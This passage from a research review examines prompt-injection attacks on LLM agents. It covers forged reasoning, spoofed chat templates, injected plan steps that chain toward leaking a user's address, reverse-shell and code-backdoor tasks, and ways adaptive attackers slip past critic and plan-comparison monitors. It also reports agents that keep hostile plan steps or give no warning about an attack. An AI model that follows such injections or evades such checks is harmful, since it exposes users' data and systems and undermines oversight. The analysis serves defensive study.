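|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
| The phrase "The user" replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five most typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped syntax turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| All style markers removed | 20% | 10% |

Replacing one two-word phrase cut success by 19 points. Even a space could matter. In this model's format, reasoning begins straight after a tag, so its opening "The" has no space in front and is a different token from a "The" in mid-sentence. Only the version without the space raised CoTness strongly. (The paper gives these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but elsewhere puts that model's success rate above 80%, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures.)

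Ye and colleagues then ranked 626 attempts (the 313 forgeries and their plain-prose versions) by CoTness. Attempts succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the time in the highest. The score depends only on the attacker's text, so it is available before the model starts its reply.

The association is strong, but it doesn't prove that the model's confusion causes the attack to succeed. The researchers edited the text, which changed both CoTness and the attack's success rate, but they did not change the hidden state directly. They also pooled the styled and plain versions, so much of the rise could reflect the difference between those two kinds of text. A probe's probabilities must add up to one, so it always assigns some role, even to text that the model may not represent as having any particular author.

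The probes cover four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot run them on the closed models that the attack also worked on. The evidence about reasoning is narrower, because the four-model comparison covered only user-style and assistant-style text, and all the CoTness results for attacks come from gpt-oss-20b. According to Ye and colleagues, that model separates the roles unusually well. In other models, a linear probe can distinguish user from assistant text but identifies reasoning less often.

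The probes predicted the success of ordinary injections better than might be expected. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command into 212 wrappers. Some wrappers stated that a user had written the command, and others imitated the chat formats of other models. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. In a regression that controlled for the role each wrapper claimed, Userness still had a coefficient of 6.01, meaning that a ten-point rise multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

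The five wrappers with the highest Userness all imitated the header of a user message. The command inside was the same in every trial, so its writing style can't explain their high scores. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this, and their full theory covers any cue an attacker can control, including plain statements of authorship and position in the text. "Style, not tags" summarises their experiments on reasoning, but their findings are broader.

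### Forged chat templates

A chat template is the set of markers that separates a model's system, user, assistant and tool messages. The model's provider may publish it or keep it private. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) kept an injection's wording the same and wrapped it in a copy of the target model's template. It put the opening demand for attention inside fake system markers and the malicious instruction inside fake user markers.

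The fake markers raised the average attack success rate across six open models from about 5% to 32% on AgentDojo and from about 15% to 46% on InjecAgent. On InjecAgent, the rate rose from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2. Grok-2's template has only a light separator between messages, so the attacker had little to imitate.

The markers had to resemble the model's own. No other model's template succeeded more than 0.3% of the time on GLM-4.5 in InjecAgent. When Chang and colleagues replaced the template's letters with characters that look the same to a person but have different codes, the success rate on three models in AgentDojo fell to about that of an injection with no template. On Qwen-3, it fell from 54.8% to 17.5%. Writing style alone can't explain this drop, since the instruction stayed the same.

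Chang and colleagues also tested a forged thought consisting of one word of assent inside fake reasoning tags. Because the word contains no argument and almost no style, any effect it has is probably due to the tags.

| Model | InjecAgent, template only | With fake thought | AgentDojo, template only | With fake thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 39.4% | 40.1% | 54.8% | 66.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 14.2% | 16.7% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
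| GLM-4.5 | 57.3% | 69.3% | 20.3% | 24.8% |

The tagged thought helped in five of the six comparisons, by 0.7 to 12 points. Tags therefore have some effect without elaborate reasoning inside them, although these tags did contain one word of assent.

A harness could respond by deleting anything in a tool result that matches a known template. Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the template's characters, which would in principle defeat a filter that looks for a fixed pattern. The altered templates still worked better than plain injections on all three models tested.

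### The same thought with and without tags

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested forged thoughts on newer open models. In the first study, the system prompt contained 150 invented customer records and a rule against disclosing them. The attacker typed a short forged thought, such as a note that the user's identity had already been verified, followed by a request for the data. The researchers ran 100 such prompts ten times on each of three models, both with and without reasoning tags around the thought, for 6,000 trials.

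| Forged thought | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tags | 13.4% | 13.5% | 10.6% |
| Without tags | 3.8% | 9.8% | 11.8% |

Reasoning tags more than tripled attack success on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The GLM result is odd because the GLM-5 family has replaced inline reasoning tags with a separate channel. Illendula and colleagues suggest that the model may have kept a weakness it learned from older formats, but they did not test this.

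The study counted an attack as successful if a complete value from the database appeared anywhere in the output. In about a fifth of these cases, the value appeared only in the model's reasoning, which many services don't show to users. Those leaks would often not reach the attacker, although anyone with access to the logs could see them. Many of the forged thoughts read more like session notes or an administrator's orders than like a model thinking, so the first study is a weak test of whether style matters.

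In the second study, the researchers put the injection in a business document that an agent had to summarise. One injected task was to open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker's machine can run commands on the agent's. The other was to add a backdoor to a software project and upload the changed code. The researchers reviewed all 1,200 transcripts by hand and counted only attacks that the agent completed.

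The comparison used three texts for each task. Two were forged thoughts, one in the style of each model under attack (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2). The third presented the same task as a security exercise in a user's voice. Each cell below gives the success rate for the reverse shell, then for the code change, with 50 runs per rate.

| Text in the document | MiniMax-M2.5, tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
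|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42%, 50% | 8%, 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20%, 14% | 6%, 2% | 16%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| User's voice | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Forged reasoning in MiniMax's own style succeeded on MiniMax in 42% of runs with tags and 8% without them. The words inside the tags were the same, so the comparison is sound, and the gap is too large to be chance at 50 runs each. MiniMax also followed GLM's reasoning with tags (17 of 100 runs) somewhat more often than its own reasoning without them (9 of 100). If only style mattered, that order should be reversed, though the counts are small.

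### The plan inside the forged thought

The comparison between voices is much harder to interpret because the versions differed in content as well as style. To obtain a forged thought, Illendula and colleagues openly asked each model to carry out the malicious task and copied the reasoning it wrote, including its solution. When MiniMax later read that text in a document, it received a worked-out plan that suited its way of solving the problem. The user's version gave only instructions and hints.

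Forged thoughts succeed up to half the time and user-voice requests fail in all 400 runs, but the difference could come from the voice, the plan or both. The researchers acknowledge this confound and propose swapping voices and plans in later work. Reasoning copied from the other model is a partial check because it also contains a plan, though that plan may suit the target less well. A better test would be to rewrite MiniMax's reasoning in plain prose with every step intact, as Ye and colleagues did with their forgeries.

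Each voice was also tested with only one text. Fifty runs show how consistently an agent responds to that text, but another forged thought in the same style might do much better or worse. The security-exercise framing may have been an unusually poor imitation of a user, since it resembles material that is common in models' training data.

Illendula and colleagues also recorded whether the agent's final answer mentioned the injection. It mentioned the user-voice request in at least 82% of runs. When the injection used MiniMax's reasoning, adding tags made both models less likely to mention it. The share of runs with no mention rose from 22% to 92% for GLM-5.2 on the reverse-shell task, and from 40% to 68% for MiniMax on the code task. But when the injection used GLM's reasoning, GLM-5.2 rarely mentioned it with or without tags, and MiniMax was slightly more likely to mention it with tags.

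An agent can ignore an attack without mentioning it. GLM-5.2 did not mention the text in 92% of runs, but the attack succeeded in none of them, so the agent had apparently ignored the text and written the summary. The user still received no warning that the document contained an attack.

### Separating wording from structure

In these experiments, "tag" can mean either the genuine marker or an attacker's imitation of it. In most current models, the genuine marker is a special token, a unit reserved for the template. If an attacker types the same characters, a careful server turns them into several ordinary tokens. The attacker wrote the tags in *ChatInject* and in Illendula and colleagues' tests, and their success shows that models respond to the appearance of structure. It does not show that genuine tags protect a model, because in every case genuine tags had already placed the attack under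 a user or tool role. Illendula and colleagues also did not separate typed tags that reach the model as its real reasoning token from those that arrive as look-alikes. The former result from a server fault, which is easier to repair than a model's response to look-alikes.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested wording and structure separately. They gave models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain phrase was a tool result. In one version, they merged several messages into one without adding fake markers, so that only the wording suggested the wrong speaker. In the other, they added fake markers to messages filled with random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker.

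Models differed in which version fooled them. The merged messages hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the fake markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with the misleading wording than with the fake markers. Edelman and colleagues caution against treating these differences as fixed traits, because a model may use different cues in different contexts.

An attacker can combine both cues. In AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out a malicious request 28.6% of the time when the user made it, and 29.7% when it came in a forged user message inside a tool result. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 49.8% and 47.8%. The models refused many of the requests, but the source made almost no difference. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. These experiments did not filter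 the attacker's text, but real tools might.

Illendula and colleagues' requests written in a user's voice failed, but these results show that such requests can work on some of the strongest models available in 2026 if they also imitate the structure of a user message.

Edelman and colleagues think training explains the pattern. In ordinary training data, wording, layout and special tokens all point to the same speaker, so a model can do well by relying on any of them. After they trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading wording, it did very well on new examples of the same kind, but its accuracy against fake markers reached at most 36.2%, and it did not improve at all against markers in its own native format. Training against fake markers gave no protection from misleading wording. In a very small model they built to study the process, training against misleading wording shifted the model's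 attention to the nearest apparent role marker, real or fake.

"Style, not tags" does not hold as a general rule, because imitated tags matter a great deal on some models and genuine role labels also have some influence. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that moving a passage to a different role changes whether a model openly flags an error in it, although for hostile content, how the text framed its own trustworthiness mattered more than the role. Ye and colleagues' broader claim that models infer authorship from cues an attacker can write still holds.

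*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formal reason why this is unsafe. If a model's trust in a message depends only on the transcript it reads, and the same transcript can result from two different origins, the model cannot tell which origin is the true one. Anyone able to write that transcript therefore gets the trust the model gives to the more trusted origin. The model can distinguish the origins only through something the attacker cannot write, such as a special token that the server never produces from outside text, or a signature that software checks outside the model.

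Edelman and colleagues point out that following the special tokens is a computation simple enough for a two-layer network. Current models receive these tokens, which are a reliable cue, but don't depend on them. That is more hopeful than if language models were inherently unable to use them, but nobody has yet shown a training method that makes a large model rely on these tokens alone.

### The cost of distrusting one's own reasoning

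Developers can still train models to recognise forged reasoning as a known type of attack. But Ye and colleagues argue that a model that cannot tell its own reasoning from an imitation would then have to treat all text that sounds like reasoning as suspect, including its own.

They expect several drawbacks. Attackers can adjust their wording until it no longer looks suspicious. The model must use some of its capacity to check genuine thoughts. And because the model no longer reliably acts on its conclusions, a person who reads its reasoning learns less about what it will do next.

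Ye and colleagues believe this has begun to happen. They report that closed models that now resist the attack seem to do so by remarking that a passage "doesn't sound like my thinking", rather than by recognising that it came from a user or a tool. The observation is informal, and they give no measurement of any loss in reasoning ability or in how well the reasoning predicts behaviour.

The dilemma is probably less severe for agents than their argument suggests, because an agent can believe a thought without treating it as permission. It could check the user's request before acting on a thought that an upload is allowed, and would then need to be suspicious only at a few consequential steps. Ye and colleagues object to defences of this kind because a model that treats every upload as suspicious may refuse a user who wants one, replacing the user's authority with its own judgement. Checking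 the user's actual request avoids some of this, but only if the model can tell which request is the user's.

The harness can identify the source of every message, and Edelman and colleagues used this to build a detector that leaves the model's reasoning alone. A probe reads the role the model appears to assign to each token, and software raises an alarm if part of a tool result registers as user text. They trained the probe on whole conversations made of random tokens, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single passages. The new probe separated harmless from successful attacks almost perfectly on new cases, and beat the best of more than 100 versions of the earlier design.

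Asking the model who wrote each passage also worked, until the attacker included an instruction on how to answer that question. Detection then fell to almost nothing on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B, but the probe still caught these attacks.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted Ye and colleagues' probes to two other open models and got weaker results. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC for successful attacks was 0.82 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.80 on Gemma-4-26B, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. This independently supports a link between perceived role and attack success, but their probes measured how much the text resembled a system message, and they warn that differences in wording and length could explain part of the result.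 A method that tracks how much the model attends to the untrusted text did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89.

These detectors all need access to the model's hidden states or attention, so only the provider or someone running an open model can use them. They also look for text posing as a user or system message, not for forged thoughts. Detecting forged thoughts would require a reliable measure of CoTness, and most models appear to separate reasoning from other text less cleanly than gpt-oss-20b does.

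## Corrupting the plan, in storage and while it is being written

An agent writes a plan once and rereads it many times, so one hostile step can influence much of what follows. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) explains that in current systems the plan is a plain-language string in the model's context, and nothing outside the model enforces it. The researchers found that agents cut their plans short in 56 execution traces, or 38.1% of their sample. In one trace, the first search failed and the agent named diamond as the answer without attempting steps two to six. They class this as plan hijacking because planted text could persuade an agent that its task is already complete, though in this trace a failed search was enough to make the agent stop early.

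An attacker needs write access to change a stored plan, but to corrupt a plan the model is still writing, they only need to get text into something the model reads.

### Extra steps in a stored plan

Patlan and colleagues tested plan injection on Agent-E, an open-source web agent in which a planner divides the user's task into steps and an executor carries them out in a browser. After each step, the planner compares progress with the plan, revises the plan if necessary and gives the executor the next step. The planner ran on GPT-4o and the executor on the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

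The researchers changed only the stored plan, P, and added the hostile steps once, to its first version. They also tested Browser-use, which has no separate plan. Its single controller picks each action from the user's goal and a record of what it has done so far. The researchers put their text into that record, so this test is a case of memory injection.

Agent-E's planner compares the steps in its plan with the user's request and often rejects unrelated ones. Patlan and colleagues therefore tried injecting three kinds of step. Suppose the user wants a recipe. An unrelated step tells the agent to send the user's address to an outside website. A task-related step might recommend a particular grocery app for the ingredients. A chained injection leads from the task to the attacker's goal through steps that each seem to justify the next: find nearby restaurants that serve the dish, look up the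 user's address to see which is closest, then send the address to the attacker's site. Chained injection extends the foot-in-the-door attack of Nakash and colleagues by making the harmless request a reason for the harmful one.

The first four rows below come from a benchmark with 15 examples of each type of task. The last two come from 45 web tasks in which the attacker wanted the user's name, date of birth and address, and the agents had extra defences against prompt injection. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure for that combination.

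| Agent and task | Unrelated step | Task-related step | Chained steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, opinions | 70.7% | 94.7% | – |
| Agent-E, facts | 0% | 18.7% | – |
| Agent-E, advertising | – | 78.7% | – |
| Agent-E, private data | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |
| Agent-E, private data on the web, defences on | – | 20.6% | 46% |
| Browser-use, private data on the web, defences on | 19% | 31% | 63% |

The agent readily accepted planted opinions, even naming a pop song as the most influential technology product, because nothing in such a question rules an answer out. But it usually resisted false answers to factual questions, such as which country has the most people.

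The private-data results matter more for security. In the first benchmark, the success rate was 35.6% with task-related steps and 53.3% with chained ones, but the sample was small. Patlan and colleagues describe five runs of each of the 15 examples, but 75 runs can't produce a rate of 35.6%. The two rates do fit 16 and 24 successes in 45 runs each, and a gap of that size could be chance. The web tasks are better evidence that chaining helps, because it at least doubled the success rate on both agents.

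Patlan and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity of meaning, because the chained texts were fairly close to both the user's task and the attacker's goal. That is plausible, but they compared texts from only the first fifth of the web tasks and did not vary similarity while holding everything else constant. They also attribute Agent-E's greater resistance to its separate planner. The planner's own contribution is uncertain, because the two agents differ in other ways, including which part of the context the researchers altered.

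Chaining also doesn't require write access. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, applies chaining through the results that an agent's tools return. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent, the attack adds a search of the user's email between the two, so that sending the email looks like a natural next step.

### Whether the comparison with prompt injection is fair

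Patlan and colleagues state in one version of their abstract that plan injection succeeds up to three times as often as comparable attacks through prompts. In the workshop version, they use the same factor to compare injections that fit the task with injections that don't. The figures in the paper's text support the workshop version. On Browser-use, injections that fit the task succeeded 63% of the time, and unrelated ones succeeded 19% of the time.

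Without defences, plan injection had no clear advantage over prompt injection, and both stole private data more than 80% of the time on both agents. The researchers then added two defences. One put delimiters around web content and told the agent to treat it as data, and the other added general safety guidelines to the system prompt. On Agent-E, these defences made attacks through web pages much less successful, even when the attacker's text appeared in every page the agent retrieved, but plan injection still succeeded 46% of the time.

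The delimiters did not enclose the stored plan, so they could hardly have protected it. A developer could not simply extend them to the plan, because they tell the agent to ignore instructions inside them, and an agent has to follow its plan. The success rate of plan injection also fell, from over 80% to 46%, so the added guidelines probably helped somewhat. The experiment is good evidence that a defence for web content leaves the agent's own store exposed, but much weaker evidence that plan injection is the more dangerous attack overall.

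The attackers also differ in the access and knowledge they need. Patlan and colleagues call their attacker restricted because it can alter only one part of the context, but most people who can post text on a web page cannot write to an agent's storage. An attacker with that access may have simpler options, such as copying private data from the same store. Agent-E's plan lasts for only one session, so the attacker has to reach it while the task is running, and has to know the task to write a convincing chain. The researchers inserted the text themselves and did not show how an attacker could.

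Even so, plan injection does have an advantage in persistence. One insertion was enough, because the planner reread it after every step.

### The same weakness in newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024. The nearest test on recent models is in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Grok-4, Grok-4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in May and June 2026 on 50 tasks such as handling email and managing files. The agent wrote a plan, reviewed it for problems and revised it over several rounds. Wang inserted one hostile step, and two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the final plan achieved the attacker's goal.

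Attack success rates ranged from 26.4% on Grok-4 to 58.0% on GPT-5.4. Wang reports an overall rate of 48.3% for attacks on the plan, compared with 1.8% when the hostile text arrived in a tool result.

The step's wording made a large difference. The step succeeded 72.4% of the time when it had a note attached explaining, in the style of the model's own reasoning, that the task depended on it. It succeeded 66.1% of the time when presented as within the agent's authorised role, and 65.8% when disguised as error handling. Framing the step with details relevant to the task worked less well, at 37.8%, and simply replacing the goal at the top of the plan almost never worked, at 4.2%. That last result agrees with Patlan and colleagues' finding that a bare hostile instruction does badly. But the most successful steps here were presented as necessary or authorised, and relevance to the task mattered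 less than it had for Agent-E.

The contrast between 48.3% and 1.8% exaggerates the difference between the two routes, because the experiment put the hostile step back whenever the agent revised its plan. This attacker could therefore write to the plan repeatedly. Wang also followed 217 plans over ten rounds of review and found that none returned to a clean state, which is unsurprising if something restores the hostile step each time.

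The rates for individual models aren't stable either. Grok-4 was the most resistant of the five on the 50 original tasks, but the least resistant, at 83.0%, on a larger set of 200 variations that GPT-5.5 wrote.

All of these figures come from a harness that recorded the agent's safety warnings but kept running. When the harness stopped at the first warning, attack success on the 50 tasks fell to 2% or less for each of the five models. So the agents could usually recognise the hostile step on review, even though they left it in the plan. Current models remain vulnerable to plan injection, but mainly when the harness ignores their warnings.

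### One injection before the plan exists

An attacker without access to storage can try to corrupt the plan as the model writes it. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) studied this in a system with a planner, an executor, and a critic that checks the plan and its results against the user's goal. In each test, all three ran on the same model, which is common because it is cheap and simple.

If g is the user's goal and x is the other material the planner reads, the clean plan is π* = P(g, x), where P now stands for the planner. The attacker adds text ε to the material, and the planner produces

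π̂ = P(g, x ⊕ ε).

Wang tested four kinds of added text, each disguised as routine output from a tool or a search. The attacker does not edit the plan directly.

| Attack | Disguise | What it tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | A retrieved document reporting that the user has clarified the request | The goal |
| Priority inversion | A compliance check that requires an extra step before all others | The order of steps |
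| Context pollution | Search results from a supposedly verified knowledge base | The facts behind the plan |
| Role confusion | A settings update from a supervising program | The agent's role and its limits |

None of them contains the phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and a keyword filter caught none of them.

However, the text was disguised only by its wording. The experiment appended it to the planner's user message, so it reached the model with a user's authority, whereas a real tool result would normally carry a tool tag. The results therefore don't show that the same text would work from a web page, and the 1.8% success rate through tool results in Wang's later study suggests that it often would not.

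Wang argues that attacks on planning are worse than attacks on a single tool call because they can change all n steps, while a corrupted tool result changes at most one. This comparison holds only if the plan stays fixed once written, and many agents revise their plans as they read. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that search for sources and write long reports, describes attacks in which a document retrieved early steers the later subtasks and the contamination spreads to the final report. In such an agent, every tool result is also input to the next plan. The attack is hard to spot because a research agent is supposed to look further into a subject.

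### StepShift, with a small example

To measure how much an injection changes a plan, Wang uses a score called StepShift, which runs from 0 for identical plans to 1 for completely different ones. The paper defines it in two ways. One counts the positions at which the steps differ:

StepShift = (number of positions *i* where s<sub>i</sub> ≠ s<sub>i</sub>*) / n

The other, which appears in the list of metrics, uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one plan into the other:

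StepShift = d<sub>edit</sub>(π*, π̂) / max(|π*|, |π̂|)

where |π| is the number of steps in a plan. The reported score is the average over many runs.

The agent that emails minutes to Dana might have a three-step plan: open the minutes, summarise them, and email the summary to Dana. Suppose an injection adds a new first step that sends a copy to an outside address. Every original step moves down one place, so all three positions differ and the first formula gives 3/3 = 1. The edit distance is 1, for the single insertion, and the longer plan has four steps, so the second formula gives 1/4 = 0.25.

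Now suppose there is no attack, but the model words two of the steps differently on another run. If any change in wording counts as a different step, both formulas give 2/3. By edit distance, harmless rewording then scores higher than a step that leaks the user's data. StepShift is therefore meaningful only when compared with a clean baseline, the score for plans written without any attack. Even a large rise above that baseline doesn't show that the plan became harmful.

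### What the nine-model results measure

Wang ran 3,479 trials on nine models, with tasks in financial reporting, medical information, coding and travel. GPT-5, the most capable of the nine, had the highest attack success rate, at 68%. Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more readily.

That conclusion depends on an unusual definition of success. An attack counts as successful if the critic reports that the plan has drifted from the goal or is unsafe, and as stealthy if the critic reports that the plan is fine, so the two rates add up to 100%. An attack that fools both the planner and the critic has a success rate of zero, and false alarms from the critic raise the success rate. A high success rate could equally indicate good detection.

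The paper's appendix includes results for clean runs, so readers can check how much of each score comes from the attack. The table averages the appendix figures over the four task types, so a few numbers differ slightly from the headline rates.

| Model | Attacked plans flagged by critic | Clean plans flagged by critic | StepShift, attacked | StepShift, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 18% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
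| Qwen-Plus | 52% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42% | 2% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Grok-3 | 41% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| o1 | 37% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5's critic flagged many clean plans, including 52% of those for travel. Subtracting the rate for clean plans leaves 51 percentage points for GPT-5 and 52 for Qwen-Plus, so GPT-5 no longer leads. StepShift ranks the models in almost the opposite order. The attacks raised StepShift by about 0.6 on Llama-4-Maverick but only about 0.2 on GPT-5 and o1, the smallest increases among models whose plans changed at all.

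Neither measure records whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, so the results can't show which model is most vulnerable. They also don't show that vulnerability rises with capability. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 obeyed only 0.2% of injected instructions, which suggests the opposite, although those instructions arrived in tool results.

Wang also concludes that concrete tasks are safer than vague ones, because an injected step stands out more in a plan with fixed dates and a budget. This conclusion is based on Qwen-Plus, which had its highest rate on financial reports and, according to the paper's main text, its lowest on travel. But on GPT-5, travel had the highest rate of the four, at 96%.

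### The model that never changed its plan

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and none of the attacks changed its plans. Wang suggests that the reasoning led the model to compare each piece of context with the user's goal and discard what did not fit.

The clean runs make it hard to accept that DeepSeek-R1 resisted the injections. Every other model varied its plans at least a little when there was no attack, but DeepSeek-R1 scored exactly 0.00 on all four types of task, clean or attacked. A model that resisted the injections should still word its plans differently from one run to the next. The scores would be the same if the experiment's software had failed to read DeepSeek-R1's output and recorded an empty plan each time.

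Results from one of the paper's own defences add to the doubt. The defence compares each plan with another model's plan and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It raised an alarm on every DeepSeek-R1 plan, although the injections had supposedly left those plans untouched.

The other reasoning models in the test, including o1 and GPT-5, did not share this resistance. The critic flagged 37% of o1's attacked plans. Reasoning may help a planner notice an injection, but these results are not good evidence that it does.

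### A test that checks what the agent did

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, tested attacks on planners using 84 tasks adapted from AgentDojo for a system with a planner and an executor. They put the attacker's text in one of three places: the planner's initial input, the planner's instructions to the executor, or the executor's report back to the planner. For each attack, they wrote a program that checked whether the harmful action had happened or the private data had leaked.

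With GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, 82.0% of attacks on the planner's input led to harmful actions, as did 60.6% of attacks on its instructions and 76.1% of attacks on the executor's report. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 88.6%, 85.4% and 77.9%. Attacks on the planner's input also leaked private data from the GPT system most often, at 72.7%.

This more firmly supports the view that the planner's input is a valuable target. Dong and colleagues suggest that a corrupted planner distorts the whole division of the task, while a corrupted executor usually spoils only its own part. But the executor's report also goes to the planner, and on Gemini it was the least effective of the three positions to attack. Attacking the second and third positions requires access to messages inside the system.

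Dong and colleagues also report that better-performing systems are easier to attack, but their evidence is weak. The harmful requests came directly from the user, so they test whether a model is willing to refuse, and the comparison covers only three pairs of models in each family. GPT-5 with GPT-5-nano completed about 72% of ordinary tasks and 82.5% of harmful ones, while GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini completed about 70% and 81.0%. Those gaps are within the variation between runs. Among the GPT pairs, the one with the weaker planner, GPT-5-mini, had the highest rate of harmful actions, at 85.0%.

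### Whether a critic on the same model misses the change

For GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the critic passed nearly every attacked plan, even though StepShift was well above its clean level. Wang calls this a correlated-agent blind spot, arguing that an injection that exploits a bias in the planner will exploit the same bias in a critic running on the same model, so a second copy adds no protection.

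To check whether the plans had departed from their goals, Wang had two models rate 200 trials on a scale from 0 to 1. Clean plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critics had passed scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the critics evidently missed some real changes.

It is much less clear that the critics missed attacked plans because they shared a model with the planner. Each of the nine systems used a single model throughout, and GPT-5's critic still flagged most attacked plans. Wang describes Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two judges, as independent of the systems under attack, but the same model had also served as a critic. Its ratings as a judge closely matched the other judge's (correlation 0.94), so it marked down plans that it had passed as a critic.

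The comparison with existing defences raises the same doubt. One of these defences asks the model that wrote the plan to critique it in a separate prompt. The paper's main text reports that this caught nothing on either model, but the appendix table shows that Llama-3.3-70B caught 100% of goal substitutions, 85% of priority inversions, 40% of context pollution and 30% of role confusion. GPT-4o caught at most 10% of any type of attack. Llama-3.3-70B could therefore detect many of the changes when the task was set up differently, while GPT-4o seems to have been a poor checker in either setup.

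Wang's explanation also requires the injection to influence the critic directly. As the paper defines it, the critic receives the goal, the plan and the executor's results, but not the extra material that the planner read. The attacker's text can reach the critic only through what the planner and executor pass on.

Other systems expose the checker to the attacker's text. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a robot controller in which the planner, the action-selection module and the verifier all read one shared context that includes the robots' observations. Text on an object in the room could mislead all three. Giving the verifier a different model would not remove that text from its input. To measure the attacks, the researchers used a separate program that read the true state of the simulation, which text in the prompt could not alter.

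A clean test would change the critic's model and its input separately. Wang's later study comes closer to this by comparing a model that reviews its own plans with one that reviews plans from another company's model. In both cases, the harness stopped at any warning. By the argument in PlanFlip, the outside reviewer should have done better, but it was the weakest of four defences, and 10.3% of attacks succeeded against it. Wang's new explanation is that companies train their models for safety in similar ways, so models from different companies share blind spots.

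The breakdown by model suggests a simpler explanation, that some models may just be worse reviewers. All the failures of outside review occurred on GPT-5.5's plans, where 33.3% of attacks succeeded and the main outside reviewer was Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also let through 14.8% of attacks on its own plans, while GPT-5.5 let none through when reviewing either its own plans or Claude's. The 338 runs were spread over four defences and three models, so the sample for each combination is small. A developer choosing a critic should probably test how well it catches bad plans before considering which company made it.

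### Comparing the plan with the goal or with a clean plan

PlanFlip includes two defences. The first, GoalAnchorCheck, asks the planner's own model to score how well each step matches the user's goal, and flags the plan if the average score is below 0.4. Averaging can easily hide a single bad step. If four steps score 0.9 and a hostile fifth scores 0, the average is 0.72 and the plan passes. The check caught 84% to 95% of attacked plans on GPT-5, depending on the attack, but only 2% to 23% on Llama-3.3-70B.

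The second defence, CrossAgentConsensus, has a model from another family write a plan from the user's goal alone. The idea is sound, because an injection in other material can't affect this second plan. The defence flags the original plan if the normalised edit distance between the two plans is above 0.4. It caught 80% to 100% of attacked plans on Llama-3.3-70B and 43% to 89% on GPT-4o.

Wang gives no false-alarm rates for either defence, so the detection rates are hard to interpret, since a check that flagged every plan would also detect every attack. The threshold of 0.4 looks far too low for CrossAgentConsensus. Two clean plans from o1 for the same kind of task differed by 0.40 on average, and by 0.54 for financial reports, and plans from two different models are likely to differ more. The defence flagged all of DeepSeek-R1's apparently unchanged plans, which suggests that it often detects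 differences between models that exist with or without an attack.

Wang's later study combined a similar comparison with a clean plan, the agent's own review and a higher threshold of 0.6. This was the most effective of the four defences tested, with 1.1% of attacks succeeding, but those attacks were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker, who used the same model to write eight versions of the hostile step and kept the best, got past the comparison in 56% to 60% of cases, usually on the first attempt.

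A hostile step can pass such a check because one extra step barely changes the score. Inserting a single step into a ten-step plan gives an edit distance of 1/11, or about 0.09, far below either threshold. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag most harmless rewording. If the harness already has a plan that no untrusted text could have influenced, it could carry out that plan instead of using it only to judge another. However, a fixed plan can't adapt to what the agent learns as it works.

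## Poisoned records kept between steps and sessions

An attacker could change Agent-E's plan only while the task was running, because the plan disappeared with the session. Other records last longer. A tool result usually stays in the context until the task ends, and a saved memory can affect requests the user makes weeks later.

### Hostile text that stays in the context

If the first tool result in a ten-step task contains a hostile paragraph, the model rereads it before every later action. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on AgentDojo without defences, grouping attacks by the number of tool calls in the task and by the call that first returned the injection.

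| Tool calls in the task | Injection at call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
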